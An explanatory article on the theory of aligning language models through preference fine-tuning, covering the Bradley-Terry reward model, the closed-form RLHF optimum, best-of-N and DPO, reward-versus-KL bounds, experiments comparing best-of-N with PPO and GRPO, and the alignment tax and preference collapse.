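# Theoretical limits on aligning language models with human preferences

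## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what would count as a limit on it?

Preference-based fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model towards the answers people choose when they compare several answers to the same prompt. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Theoretical work on its limits examines how far such training can improve a model, even in principle, and what trade-offs that improvement requires. Most of the results concern either the objective that the training maximises, which is a short formula, or the comparisons used to train the model.

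A language model is first trained to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and writes by sampling one token at a time from those probabilities. The resulting text may not look like an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no training beyond text prediction. The model continued with George W. Bush's name, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on a Llama 3.1 model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

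Several kinds of training come between the two. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning works on whole responses and raises the probability of those that people judge better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest, uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. RLHF drew most of the attention in early 2023, and Lambert now treats it as one part of a longer process.

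Theorists generally use "base model" for whatever model enters the preference stage. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses it for a model that has already gone through pretraining and instruction tuning, so distance from the base model is distance from a model that already answers questions, not from the raw predictor in Lambert's example. The paper writes the base model as π_base, and other papers call it the reference policy. A policy, written π, is any model treated as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

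### From comparisons to a reward

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for preference-based fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked four to nine machine-written responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used the pairwise comparisons in these rankings (36 in a ranking of nine) to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They then trained the policy, which is the language model itself, to score well on the reward model. The contractors preferred the largest resulting model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

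Turning comparisons into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a score r(x, y) and only the difference between two scores matters:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here y₁ ≻ y₂ means that a person prefers y₁ to y₂, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. If the two responses have equal scores, the probability that the person prefers y₁ is 50%. It rises to 73% if y₁ scores 1 higher and to 88% if it scores 2 higher. When people's utilities already have a fixed scale, a factor β multiplies the difference in utility and sets how strongly choices depend on it. At β = 0 both responses are equally likely to be chosen, and at large β people nearly always choose the better one.

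Fitting the reward model means finding the r that makes the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently minimising the logistic loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. A pair in the right order with a lead of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and the same lead in the wrong direction adds 2.13. Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so comparisons can at best show how much better one response is than another. They cannot show whether either is any good.

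### The objective and its exact solution

A policy trained on the score alone would end up giving a single top-scoring response to each prompt, possibly one far from anything the contractors had judged. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. For each prompt, the policy should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_base), with y drawn from π.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in this formula is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] over the policy's own responses, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. A smaller λ lets the policy move further from the base model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which writes β for λ, justifies the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained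 on and that the policy should keep some variety. Many researchers also use the KL divergence as a proxy for how much of the base model's general ability survives. Whether alignment must reduce ability, the "alignment tax", is a separate question.

The best policy has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Write the objective as one average and take out the factor −λ:

E[r − λ log(π / π_base)] = −λ E[log(π / (π_base · exp(r/λ)))]

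The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z(x) = Σ π_base(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ), makes it one:

π_opt(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The objective now equals −λ KL(π ‖ π_opt) + λ log Z(x). Only the first term depends on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_opt, so π_opt is the unique maximizer.

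So the optimum multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the preferences as the evidence. A response with a base probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

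Take a base model that gives a good answer (reward 1) 10% of the time and a poor one (reward 0) 90% of the time. The formula gives:

| λ | Probability of the good answer | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no training | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) by solving the same formula for the reward, which gives r = λ log(π_opt / π_base) + λ log Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and is infeasible to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the Z(x) term cancels. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons by minimising a logistic loss, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the ideal case DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, π_opt, so a limit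 on π_opt applies to both.

Best-of-N requires no training. It draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the resulting distribution in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If no two responses have the same reward, the probability of returning y is F(y)^N − G(y)^N, where F(y) is the probability that a response from the base model scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. This too reweights the base model by reward, and raising N has much the same effect as lowering λ. In the example above, best-of-10 returns the good answer 65% of the time.

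*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes Nash learning, which replaces the score with a model of how often people prefer one response to another and looks for a policy that no rival policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. The preference model doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it can represent cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A.

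### What a limit can mean

An impossibility theorem lists some conditions and proves that no method meets them all. The cycle just described gives a small example, because a reward function that reproduced it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is a contradiction. Getting around such a result requires giving up one of the conditions, as Nash learning does when it stops asking for one score per response. More data and better optimisation don't help. Disputes over impossibility theorems therefore tend to be about whether all the conditions were worth having.

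A lower bound on the loss is a number such that every method loses at least that much on some instance. Suppose people have compared responses A and B, but nobody has judged C. A is worth 1, and C is worth either 0 or 2, with the same recorded comparisons in both cases. A method that answers C with probability p, and A otherwise, loses p on average if C is worth 0 and 1 − p if C is worth 2. Whatever p is, at least one of those losses is 1/2 or more. Which instance is bad depends on the method, so the proof does not identify a single instance on which every method fails. For example, always answering A loses nothing if C is worth 0.

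The table above traces a trade-off curve, which shows how far a policy must move from the base model to reach a given reward. The first 13 percentage points of reward take 0.07 nats, and the last 14 take about 0.7. With only two responses, any policy that favours the good answer lies on the curve. With more responses, a policy can fall below it, getting less reward than its distance from the base model would allow. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured that shortfall on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N came close to the curve, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, stayed well below it.

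### Worst cases and actual models

A lower bound that holds "on some instance" deserves caution, because the instance need not resemble any model in use. A result from Beirami and colleagues shows how wide the gap can be, although it concerns the error of a formula and not the loss of a method. Researchers had commonly taken the KL divergence between best-of-N and the base model to be log N − (N − 1)/N. If the base model has two equally likely responses, with rewards 0 and 1, the formula gives 1.84 nats for N = 16, but the true value is 0.69. The true value cannot exceed log 2 for any N, while the formula grows without bound, so the formula's error on this instance also grows without bound.

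Now suppose a model gives no response a probability above one in a million, which is plausible for paragraph-long answers. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For N = 16 that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is nearly exact here, although it failed in the coin example.

The two cases differ in whether the N draws are likely to contain repeats. One can check this, and it depends on the prompt as much as on the model. Even a very large model behaves like the coin when a question calls for a bare yes or no. One can test the relevance of any worst-case theorem in the same way, by finding the feature that makes the bad instance bad and checking whether real models, prompts or people have it.

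An earlier paper, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), sorts the problems of RLHF without relying on proofs. It calls a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if only a method that is no longer RLHF could overcome it. It counts careless mistakes by labellers as tractable, but counts people's inability to judge difficult work and the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental. A footnote calls the distinction soft. The distinction is also specific to RLHF, while many theorems apply more widely. Preference cycles would presumably count as fundamental because handling them means abandoning the reward model, but Nash learning can handle them. The lower bound of 1/2 in the example above applies to both Nash learning and RLHF.

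### The favourable case

In the case most favourable to preference-based fine-tuning, only the KL penalty prevents the policy from giving the best responses the base model can produce. This case requires three assumptions, and much of the theory consists of dropping them one at a time.

One assumption is that the reward is correct. The true reward is the score that expresses what people want, but training uses only a learned approximation of it, called the proxy reward. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups, their reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied the training data 72% of the time, and the choices of a group left out of training 70% of the time. The incorrect predictions are due partly to error in the model and partly to disagreement among the labellers.

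Another assumption is that people agree, apart from noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting one score to everyone's comparisons treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as random error around a shared judgement. The agreement rate alone cannot show whether that is right. Any two of the InstructGPT labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If all pairs of responses were equally hard, people who share a single standard and each pick the better response 84% of the time would agree at that rate. So would a group split 84% to 16% into two camps that always make opposite choices.

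The remaining assumption is unlimited feedback. To isolate how the Bradley-Terry fit handles disagreement, Halpern and colleagues assume that the exact preference probability is available for every pair of candidate responses and that the reward model can give each response any score. Actual data sets contain far too few comparisons to meet the first condition. The 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT yield at most 1.2 million comparisons, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion different two-token responses.

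## How much reward can be gained without moving far from the base model?

Even if the reward is correct, so that a higher score always means a better answer, training can raise the average score only by moving the policy away from the base model, which increases the KL divergence between the two. In May 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple published an exact formula for the largest possible gain and a way to estimate it without any training.

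### An exact formula for the gain

The derivation starts from the closed-form optimum π_opt, solved for the reward as in DPO:

r(x, y) = λ log[π_opt(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

Because this holds response by response, one can average both sides over the responses of either model. Averaging over π_opt turns the log ratio into a KL divergence:

E_opt[r] = λ KL(π_opt ‖ π_base) + λ log Z

Averaging over the base model gives the divergence in the other direction, with a minus sign because the ratio is now upside down:

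E_base[r] = −λ KL(π_base ‖ π_opt) + λ log Z

Subtracting the second line from the first removes log Z and leaves the rise in average reward:

gain = λ [KL(π_opt ‖ π_base) + KL(π_base ‖ π_opt)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which is symmetric. The formula holds for any reward and any model, as long as the averages in it are finite.

In the earlier two-response example, λ = 0.5 raises the probability of the good answer from 0.1 to 0.451, a gain of 0.351. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.408 nats, and the divergence of the base model from the aligned model is 0.294 nats. Their sum is 0.702, and multiplying it by λ gives the gain of 0.351.

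The same algebra shows how much any other policy loses. Averaging the formula for r over the responses of a policy π gives

E_π[r] = λ KL(π ‖ π_base) − λ KL(π ‖ π_opt) + λ log Z

A policy π at the same distance from the base model as π_opt therefore earns exactly λ KL(π ‖ π_opt) less reward than π_opt. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) used this fact to bound how far a near-optimal policy can be from π_opt. If a method stays within the KL budget and comes within ε of the best reward possible under that budget, its policy is at most ε/λ nats from π_opt. Two methods that both come close to the best reward under the same budget must therefore end up with nearly the same distribution over answers, however differently they work.

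### Estimating the limit from the base model

As it stands the formula is circular, since computing it requires the optimal model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues get round this by treating π_opt as a reweighted base model. Each response has the weight w = exp(r/λ)/Z, and the average weight under the base model is 1. An average over π_opt is then a weighted average over the base model, so

gain = E_base[r · w] − E_base[r] = Cov_base(r, w)

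which is the covariance between a response's reward and its weight. In the example a good answer has weight 4.51 and a poor one 0.61, and the covariance is 0.1 × 4.51 − 0.1 = 0.351. The distance comes from the same ingredients, because KL(π_opt ‖ π_base) = E_opt[r]/λ − log Z. Here that is 0.902 − 0.494 = 0.408.

A developer can therefore plot the best attainable reward against KL divergence by sampling responses from the base model, scoring them, and repeating the calculation for many values of λ. The Apple team found that about 1,000 samples per prompt gave almost the same curve as 10,000 over most of its length.

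The estimate becomes unreliable when λ is small, because exp(r/λ) then puts nearly all the weight on the few best samples. If a base model writes an outstanding answer once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 1,000 samples will not include it 90% of the time. A policy with a small enough λ would still produce that answer almost always.

### The square-root bound

The formula contains λ, so it does not directly show how the gain grows with the KL budget. In earlier experiments the gain had grown roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that this rate is a ceiling when the base model's rewards have thin tails, a result that Mroueh and Nitsure kept in a two-author version of the paper. "Thin" here means sub-Gaussian: for some σ and every number t,

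log E_base[exp(t(r − E_base[r]))] ≤ σ²t²/2

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. Under this condition, every policy obeys

gain ≤ √(2σ² KL(π ‖ π_base))

The proof relies on one fact from the derivation of π_opt, which is that no policy can raise the RLHF objective above λ log Z. Subtracting the base model's average reward from both sides of this inequality gives gain − λ KL ≤ λ log E_base[exp((r − E_base[r])/λ)]. By the sub-Gaussian condition with t = 1/λ, the right-hand side is at most σ²/(2λ), so the gain is at most λ KL + σ²/(2λ) for any λ. Choosing λ = σ/√(2KL) minimizes this limit and gives the square-root bound.

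For rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2 always satisfies the condition, and the bound becomes √(KL/2). In the two-response example, the bound is 0.452 at a KL divergence of 0.408 nats, while the largest possible gain is 0.351.

Mroueh points out that no better algorithm can exceed this limit, and that only a base model with fatter reward tails, meaning one that produces very high-reward responses more often, could raise it. For example, suppose two base models both have rewards with a standard deviation of 1, but one has a normal distribution and the other an exponential distribution, which has a much longer upper tail. Raising the average reward by 10 takes at least 50 nats with the first model and at least 7.6 with the second.

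### Does the exact formula disprove square-root scaling?

The formula derived by Monteiro Paes and colleagues contradicts their claims that their result disproves the earlier belief in square-root scaling and that no policy can achieve Mroueh's bound.

Suppose the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that distribution by exp(r/λ) moves its mean up by σ²/λ and leaves its spread unchanged, so the gain is σ²/λ. Both KL divergences equal σ²/(2λ²), and λ times their sum is again σ²/λ, as the formula requires. Eliminating λ gives

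gain = σ√(2KL)

This equals Mroueh's upper bound at every distance from the base model. A divergence of two nats gives a gain of 2σ, and a gain of 4σ requires eight nats. Although the formula multiplies the divergence by λ, the gain is not linear in the divergence, because λ has to shrink for the policy to move further. In the Gaussian case, doubling the gain means halving λ and quadrupling the divergence.

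An actual model has finitely many responses of any given length, so its rewards can only approximate a normal distribution. But even in the two-response example, the gain equals the bound at one point. The smallest σ² that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition in that example is 0.182. With this value, the gain and the bound are both 0.8 at λ = 0.228, where the good answer has a probability of 90%.

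Close to the base model, the gain also generally grows with the square root of the KL divergence. When λ is large, the gain is approximately Var(r)/λ and each divergence is approximately Var(r)/(2λ²), so the gain is approximately √(2 Var(r) · KL). *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same form for small policy updates, where a KL budget of δ allows a gain of √(2δ) times a constant, plus an error of order δ. In the two-response example at λ = 5, the square-root approximation gives 0.0190 and the true gain is 0.0195.

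Farther from the base model, the curve depends on the reward distribution. In the two-response example, the gain cannot exceed 0.9 and the divergence cannot exceed 2.30 nats, while a square-root curve would keep rising. With exponential tails, the growth becomes almost linear. The exact formula therefore rules out a universal square-root law, which Mroueh had not claimed. The Apple paper also misstates the bound as √(σKL). If σ is the standard deviation, the gain for a Gaussian reward with σ above 1/2 exceeds that bound at every distance.

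### What best-of-N costs in KL divergence

Best-of-N uses the reward only to rank responses. Let u be a response's percentile under the base model, as a number between 0 and 1. If there are no ties, u is uniform for a single draw, and the best of N draws has density N u^(N−1). The divergence between the two is

∫ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is an upper limit, not an exact value. Mroueh's proof explains why the formula is never too low. One can generate a response by drawing a percentile and looking up the response at that rank. Processing two random quantities in the same way never increases the divergence between them, and looking up the response reduces it if several percentiles lead to the same response. (Mroueh uses exponential variables instead of percentiles, but the argument is the same.) The proof also covers reward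 models that give different responses the same score.

Each doubling of N therefore adds at most 0.69 nats to this limit. With a Gaussian reward the best possible gain at any distance is σ√(2KL), so it is easy to see how well best-of-N spends its nats. For σ = 1:

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-N | Best possible gain at that distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
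| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

Best-of-N achieves 91% of the possible gain at N = 2 and 95% at N = 10,000, even though it does not use the size of the rewards.

### When is best-of-N close to optimal?

Best-of-N multiplies a response's base probability by N u^(N−1), while π_opt multiplies it by exp(r/λ)/Z. The two agree for every response only if

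r = b + λ(N − 1) log u

for some constant b. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved this for outputs of a single token with distinct rewards. Such a reward has a maximum at b and a long tail of bad responses below it. It requires a continuous range of outputs, which no language model has, but the discrepancy fades quickly in a discrete version. With d equally likely tokens and N = 10, the divergence between the two policies is about 0.16/d², or 0.000016 nats for a vocabulary of only 100.

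Other results replace the condition on the reward with a different measure of success or a simpler model of language. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses the win rate, the probability that an aligned model's answer beats one from the base model. The win rate depends only on how answers rank, which suits best-of-N. Best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N + 1), which is at most 1 percentage point below the best possible at the same KL divergence. The gap is largest at N = 2.

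Yang and colleagues studied ordinary reward instead, for a model that chooses each token independently of the others and a reward that adds up over tokens. For a KL budget of Δ, best-of-N with N = exp(Δ) samples reaches the same expected reward as the optimal policy in the limit of long responses. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Such models are closer to how a language model works, though the reward must still be a sum of local terms.

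Both limits hold the KL budget per token fixed, so N must grow exponentially with response length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer would need about 22,000 samples. The theorems make it less surprising that best-of-N does well, but they do not show that best-of-16 is near-optimal for an actual chatbot.

Best-of-N does badly in some simple cases. Suppose half of the base model's responses have a reward of 0 and the other half have rewards of almost exactly 1, with tiny differences that still let the reward model rank them. Best-of-4 returns a good response 94% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the base model. A policy that only raises the total probability of the good half reaches the same 94% with 0.46 nats. At N = 16, best-of-N has a divergence of 1.84 nats, although a policy can avoid the bad half entirely with only 0.69. The extra divergence comes from favouring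 some good responses over others that are almost equally good.

Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, proposed a method that takes the size of the rewards into account. It draws N responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), so negligible differences in reward usually have little effect on the choice. The divergence between its output distribution and π_opt shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the example they plot, plain best-of-N stays far from the optimal curve until N reaches about 50, while the soft version can come close at small N if λ is not too small.

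### The Apple experiments

Experiments are therefore needed to show how close best-of-N comes to the limit in practice. For summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the TL;DR data set of Reddit posts and Pythia-1B, a small open model already trained on examples of such summaries. For safety, they used Zephyr-7B and BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In each case, they treated a reward model of the same size as the policy, fitted to pairwise preferences, as the correct reward. The experiments thus test how well each method optimises a given score, not whether people would agree with that score.

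The team estimated the theoretical limit from 10,000 base-model responses per prompt, with λ between 0.01 and 10. They ran best-of-N for N up to 10,000, and they trained 28 policies with PPO and 28 with GRPO under different settings. The highest gains within the range of KL divergence that the estimated limit covers (up to 7.96 nats for TL;DR and 9.14 for BeaverTails) were:

| Method | TL;DR summaries | BeaverTails safety |
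| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical limit | 0.387 | 2.764 |
| Best-of-N | 0.385 | 2.722 |
| GRPO, best run | 0.282 | 2.117 |
| PPO, best run | 0.214 | 2.084 |

Best-of-N reached at least 98% of the limit on both tasks. The best reinforcement-learning runs reached about three quarters of it on BeaverTails, and the best PPO run reached 55% on TL;DR. Even 55% is generous, because the team judged PPO's two highest-scoring TL;DR runs too noisy for the main comparison, and the next best gained 0.187. The methods may have reached these maxima at different distances from the base model, but the plotted curves show the same pattern at every distance tested.

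The agreement between best-of-n and the estimated limit is more informative at small and moderate distances from the base model, where the estimate is reliable, than at the far end of the curves. With n samples, the estimated divergence cannot exceed log n, which is 9.21 nats for 10,000 samples, and the BeaverTails curve stops at 9.14. At that point, the estimated limit and best-of-10,000 both depend on the best few of 10,000 responses, so they are almost guaranteed to agree closely.

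Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the shortfall of PPO and GRPO to a structural limitation of current reinforcement-learning methods. That may be right, but best-of-N also has an easier task, because it runs a new search for every prompt, whereas a trained policy has to use one set of weights for all prompts. The experiments cover only two fairly small models, and they don't show whether the shortfall comes from a poor training algorithm or from a network that cannot represent π_opt well.

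### Other penalties and the price of sampling

The exact formula applies to one objective, expected reward minus a penalty on KL(π ‖ π_base). Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave other divergences, win-rate objectives and per-token penalties to future work. The choice of penalty can change how methods rank. Best-of-100 is 3.6 nats from the base model by the usual measure, assuming no ties. In the reverse direction, KL(π_base ‖ π), it is 94 nats away by Mroueh's formula, N − 1 − log N, because best-of-100 almost never returns a response from the lower half of the base model's reward distribution. For a Gaussian reward, the optimal policy that is 3.6 nats away by the usual measure is also 3.6 nats away in the reverse direction. A penalty on the reverse divergence would therefore count heavily against best-of-N.

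The KL divergence also doesn't measure computation. If no two responses tie in reward, reaching a distance of K nats by best-of-N takes roughly e^(K+1) responses to every prompt, which is about 400 for five nats and 10,000 for the largest distance in the Apple experiments, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning generates only one. Developers have also fine-tuned models to imitate the output of best-of-N, which moves the extra computation from use to training. This has the same difficulty as PPO and GRPO, because a single set of weights must fit a near-optimal distribution.

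## Does theory show that alignment must cost capability?

Many researchers suspect that preference fine-tuning carries an alignment tax, a loss of general ability as the policy moves away from the base model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a model's score on general tests before alignment minus its score afterwards, so the tax can be negative if alignment improves the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines it as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, which makes the loss true by definition. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that usefulness must fall.

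### The cost in prediction

One loss is certain. A model's log-loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that text, and pretraining consists of making the average log-loss small. If the text comes from the base model itself, the average log-loss of a policy π is

E_base[−log π(y|x)] = E_base[−log π_base(y|x)] + KL(π_base ‖ π)

The first term on the right is the base model's own loss, so the KL divergence equals the increase in loss. Any change, by any method, therefore makes the model worse at predicting the base model's text. In the two-response example with λ = 0.5, the loss rises by 0.294 nats, from 0.325 to 0.619.

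But the model in that example has improved, since it now gives the good answer 45% of the time, up from 10%. Good answers contribute −0.151 to the increase, and poor answers contribute +0.445. The model has become worse only at predicting poor answers, because it is now less likely to write them.

The base model's own text is also an odd test set. For π_opt, the log-loss on a response changes by log Z − r/λ, so the average loss on responses from another source falls whenever their average reward exceeds λ log Z. In the example this threshold is 0.247, so the aligned model predicts a collection of answers better than the base model does if more than about a quarter of them are good.

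Every change to the base model will raise its loss on a given outside text only if the model is already the best possible predictor of that text. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicit in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They equate the loss of a skill with KL(π_base ‖ π) on that skill's data, assuming that the starting model already reproduces the ideal responses exactly, and they call this assumption idealised.

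### KL divergence as a stand-in for capability

Using the KL divergence from the base model as a proxy for retained ability is partly justified, because the divergence limits how much ability can be lost. If a task is scored between 0 and 1, the average score can fall by at most √(KL/2), by the same bound that limits the reward gain. A policy 0.02 nats from the base model can therefore lose at most 10 percentage points. At two nats the bound reaches 100 points and no longer restricts the loss. The divergence must also be measured on the task's own prompts, since a small divergence on chat prompts doesn't limit the loss on mathematics.

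There is no matching lower bound on how much capability a model loses as it moves away from the base model. Suppose a base model has 100 equally likely ways of wording a correct answer, and training leaves only one of them. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model is then 4.6 nats, although every answer is still correct.

The covariance formula for the reward gain shows which way ability will move, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove it for any score s, including scores that training ignores:

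change in average s = Cov_base(s, w), where w = exp(r/λ)/Z

The optimal policy gets worse at a task exactly when responses with higher rewards tend to have lower task scores. For example, a base model might be polite 40% of the time and correct 50% of the time, with a reward of 1 for polite answers and 0 for curt ones. At λ = 0.5, the share of polite answers rises to 83%. If three quarters of the polite answers and one third of the curt ones are correct, accuracy rises to 68%. If one quarter of the polite answers and two thirds of the curt ones are correct, accuracy falls to 32%. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.39 nats in both cases.

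### Preference collapse

Alignment can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, even when the reward is correct. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 60% of people prefer coffee to tea. Under the Bradley-Terry model the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and the formula for π_opt becomes

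odds of coffee = odds under the base model × (0.6/0.4)^(1/λ)

With an even base model and λ = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1. A 60/40 split among people has become a 98/2 split in the model. The aligned model's share of coffee depends on both λ and the base model:

| Base model's share of coffee | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
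| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

Only the even base model with λ = 1 reproduces the 60%. A developer could correct the first row by setting λ to 0.156, but other prompts would need other values, and no positive λ corrects the last row. As λ approaches zero, the minority's share vanishes. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early doesn't remove it either, because training approaches a biased optimum.

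They then worked out which penalty would make the policy match people's preferences, so that π(y|x) is proportional to exp r(x, y). Replace the KL penalty with an unknown function R of a response's probability, and maximise the sum of π(r + R(π)) over responses. At the optimum, r plus the derivative of πR(π) must be the same for every response. Matching requires r = log π + constant, so the derivative of πR(π) must equal −log π + constant. Integrating gives

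R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so they can be dropped. This leaves E[r − log π], which doesn't include the base model or a weight to tune. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are.

The proof assumes that the network can represent any distribution and that training finds the global optimum. The result matches actual people's preferences only if the reward model is also right about those preferences for every possible response, and the method first failed on this condition. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about e^1082 strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Unless the reward model scores typical nonsense more than 1,000 points below a good answer, the nonsense gets almost all of the probability.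 Training OPT-1.3B this way gave a perplexity (the exponential of the log-loss per token) of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF.

Xiao and colleagues fixed the method by keeping −log π for meaningful responses and using −log(π/ε), with a very small ε, for the rest. The optimum then matches preferences among the meaningful responses. This amounts to a KL penalty with λ = 1 towards a reference that gives all meaningful responses equal weight, so the method still needs some way to exclude nonsense, as the base model otherwise would. In their experiments, the divergence between the model's answers and the preferences in the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

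Whether collapse counts as lost capability depends on why labellers split 60/40. Xiao and colleagues want a model to match the split only where a question has no single correct answer. Their example is a restaurant chain that needs to know what share of its customers would choose a vegan dish. If 40% of labellers had misread a proof, a model that matched the split would be wrong 40% of the time, and collapse to 98/2 would be an improvement.

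The same exponent can damage calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 70% and such answers are right 70% of the time. If labellers also favour the answer 70 to 30, training at λ = 0.5 raises its probability to 93% without making it more likely to be right. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found a severe loss of calibration after post-training and argue that it belongs in the alignment tax. But the damage need not be permanent, as they also report that model merging, which combines the weights of several models, produced models that were both more capable and more reliable.

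### Bounds for training on two objectives

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) study the reverse order of training, in which an aligned model learns a new task. The main worry is how much safety it loses. They measure a safety gap and a task gap, each the amount by which the model's log-loss exceeds the lowest possible value.

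In their first setting, the developer trains on the task and adds a penalty, with weight c, for the loss on a set of safety data. These data may be a proxy, since the original alignment data are often unavailable. The limit on the safety gap has one term that shrinks as 1/c and others that grow with the difference between the proxy and original data, both in the prompts and in the target responses. The task gap satisfies

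task gap ≤ c Σ D(x) KL(safety target ‖ task target)

where D(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the proxy data and the sum covers only prompts that occur in both data sets. Chen and colleagues call this context overlap.

The proof compares the trained model with a hypothetical hybrid that follows the task data on every task prompt and the safety data everywhere else. The hybrid has no task gap, and its safety gap comes only from shared prompts. The trained model minimises the combined loss, so its combined loss is no higher than the hybrid's. If the data sets share no prompts, the bound is zero and the model learns the task perfectly, however heavy the penalty. This comes close to showing that alignment need not reduce capability, but it assumes that one set of weights can produce the hybrid.

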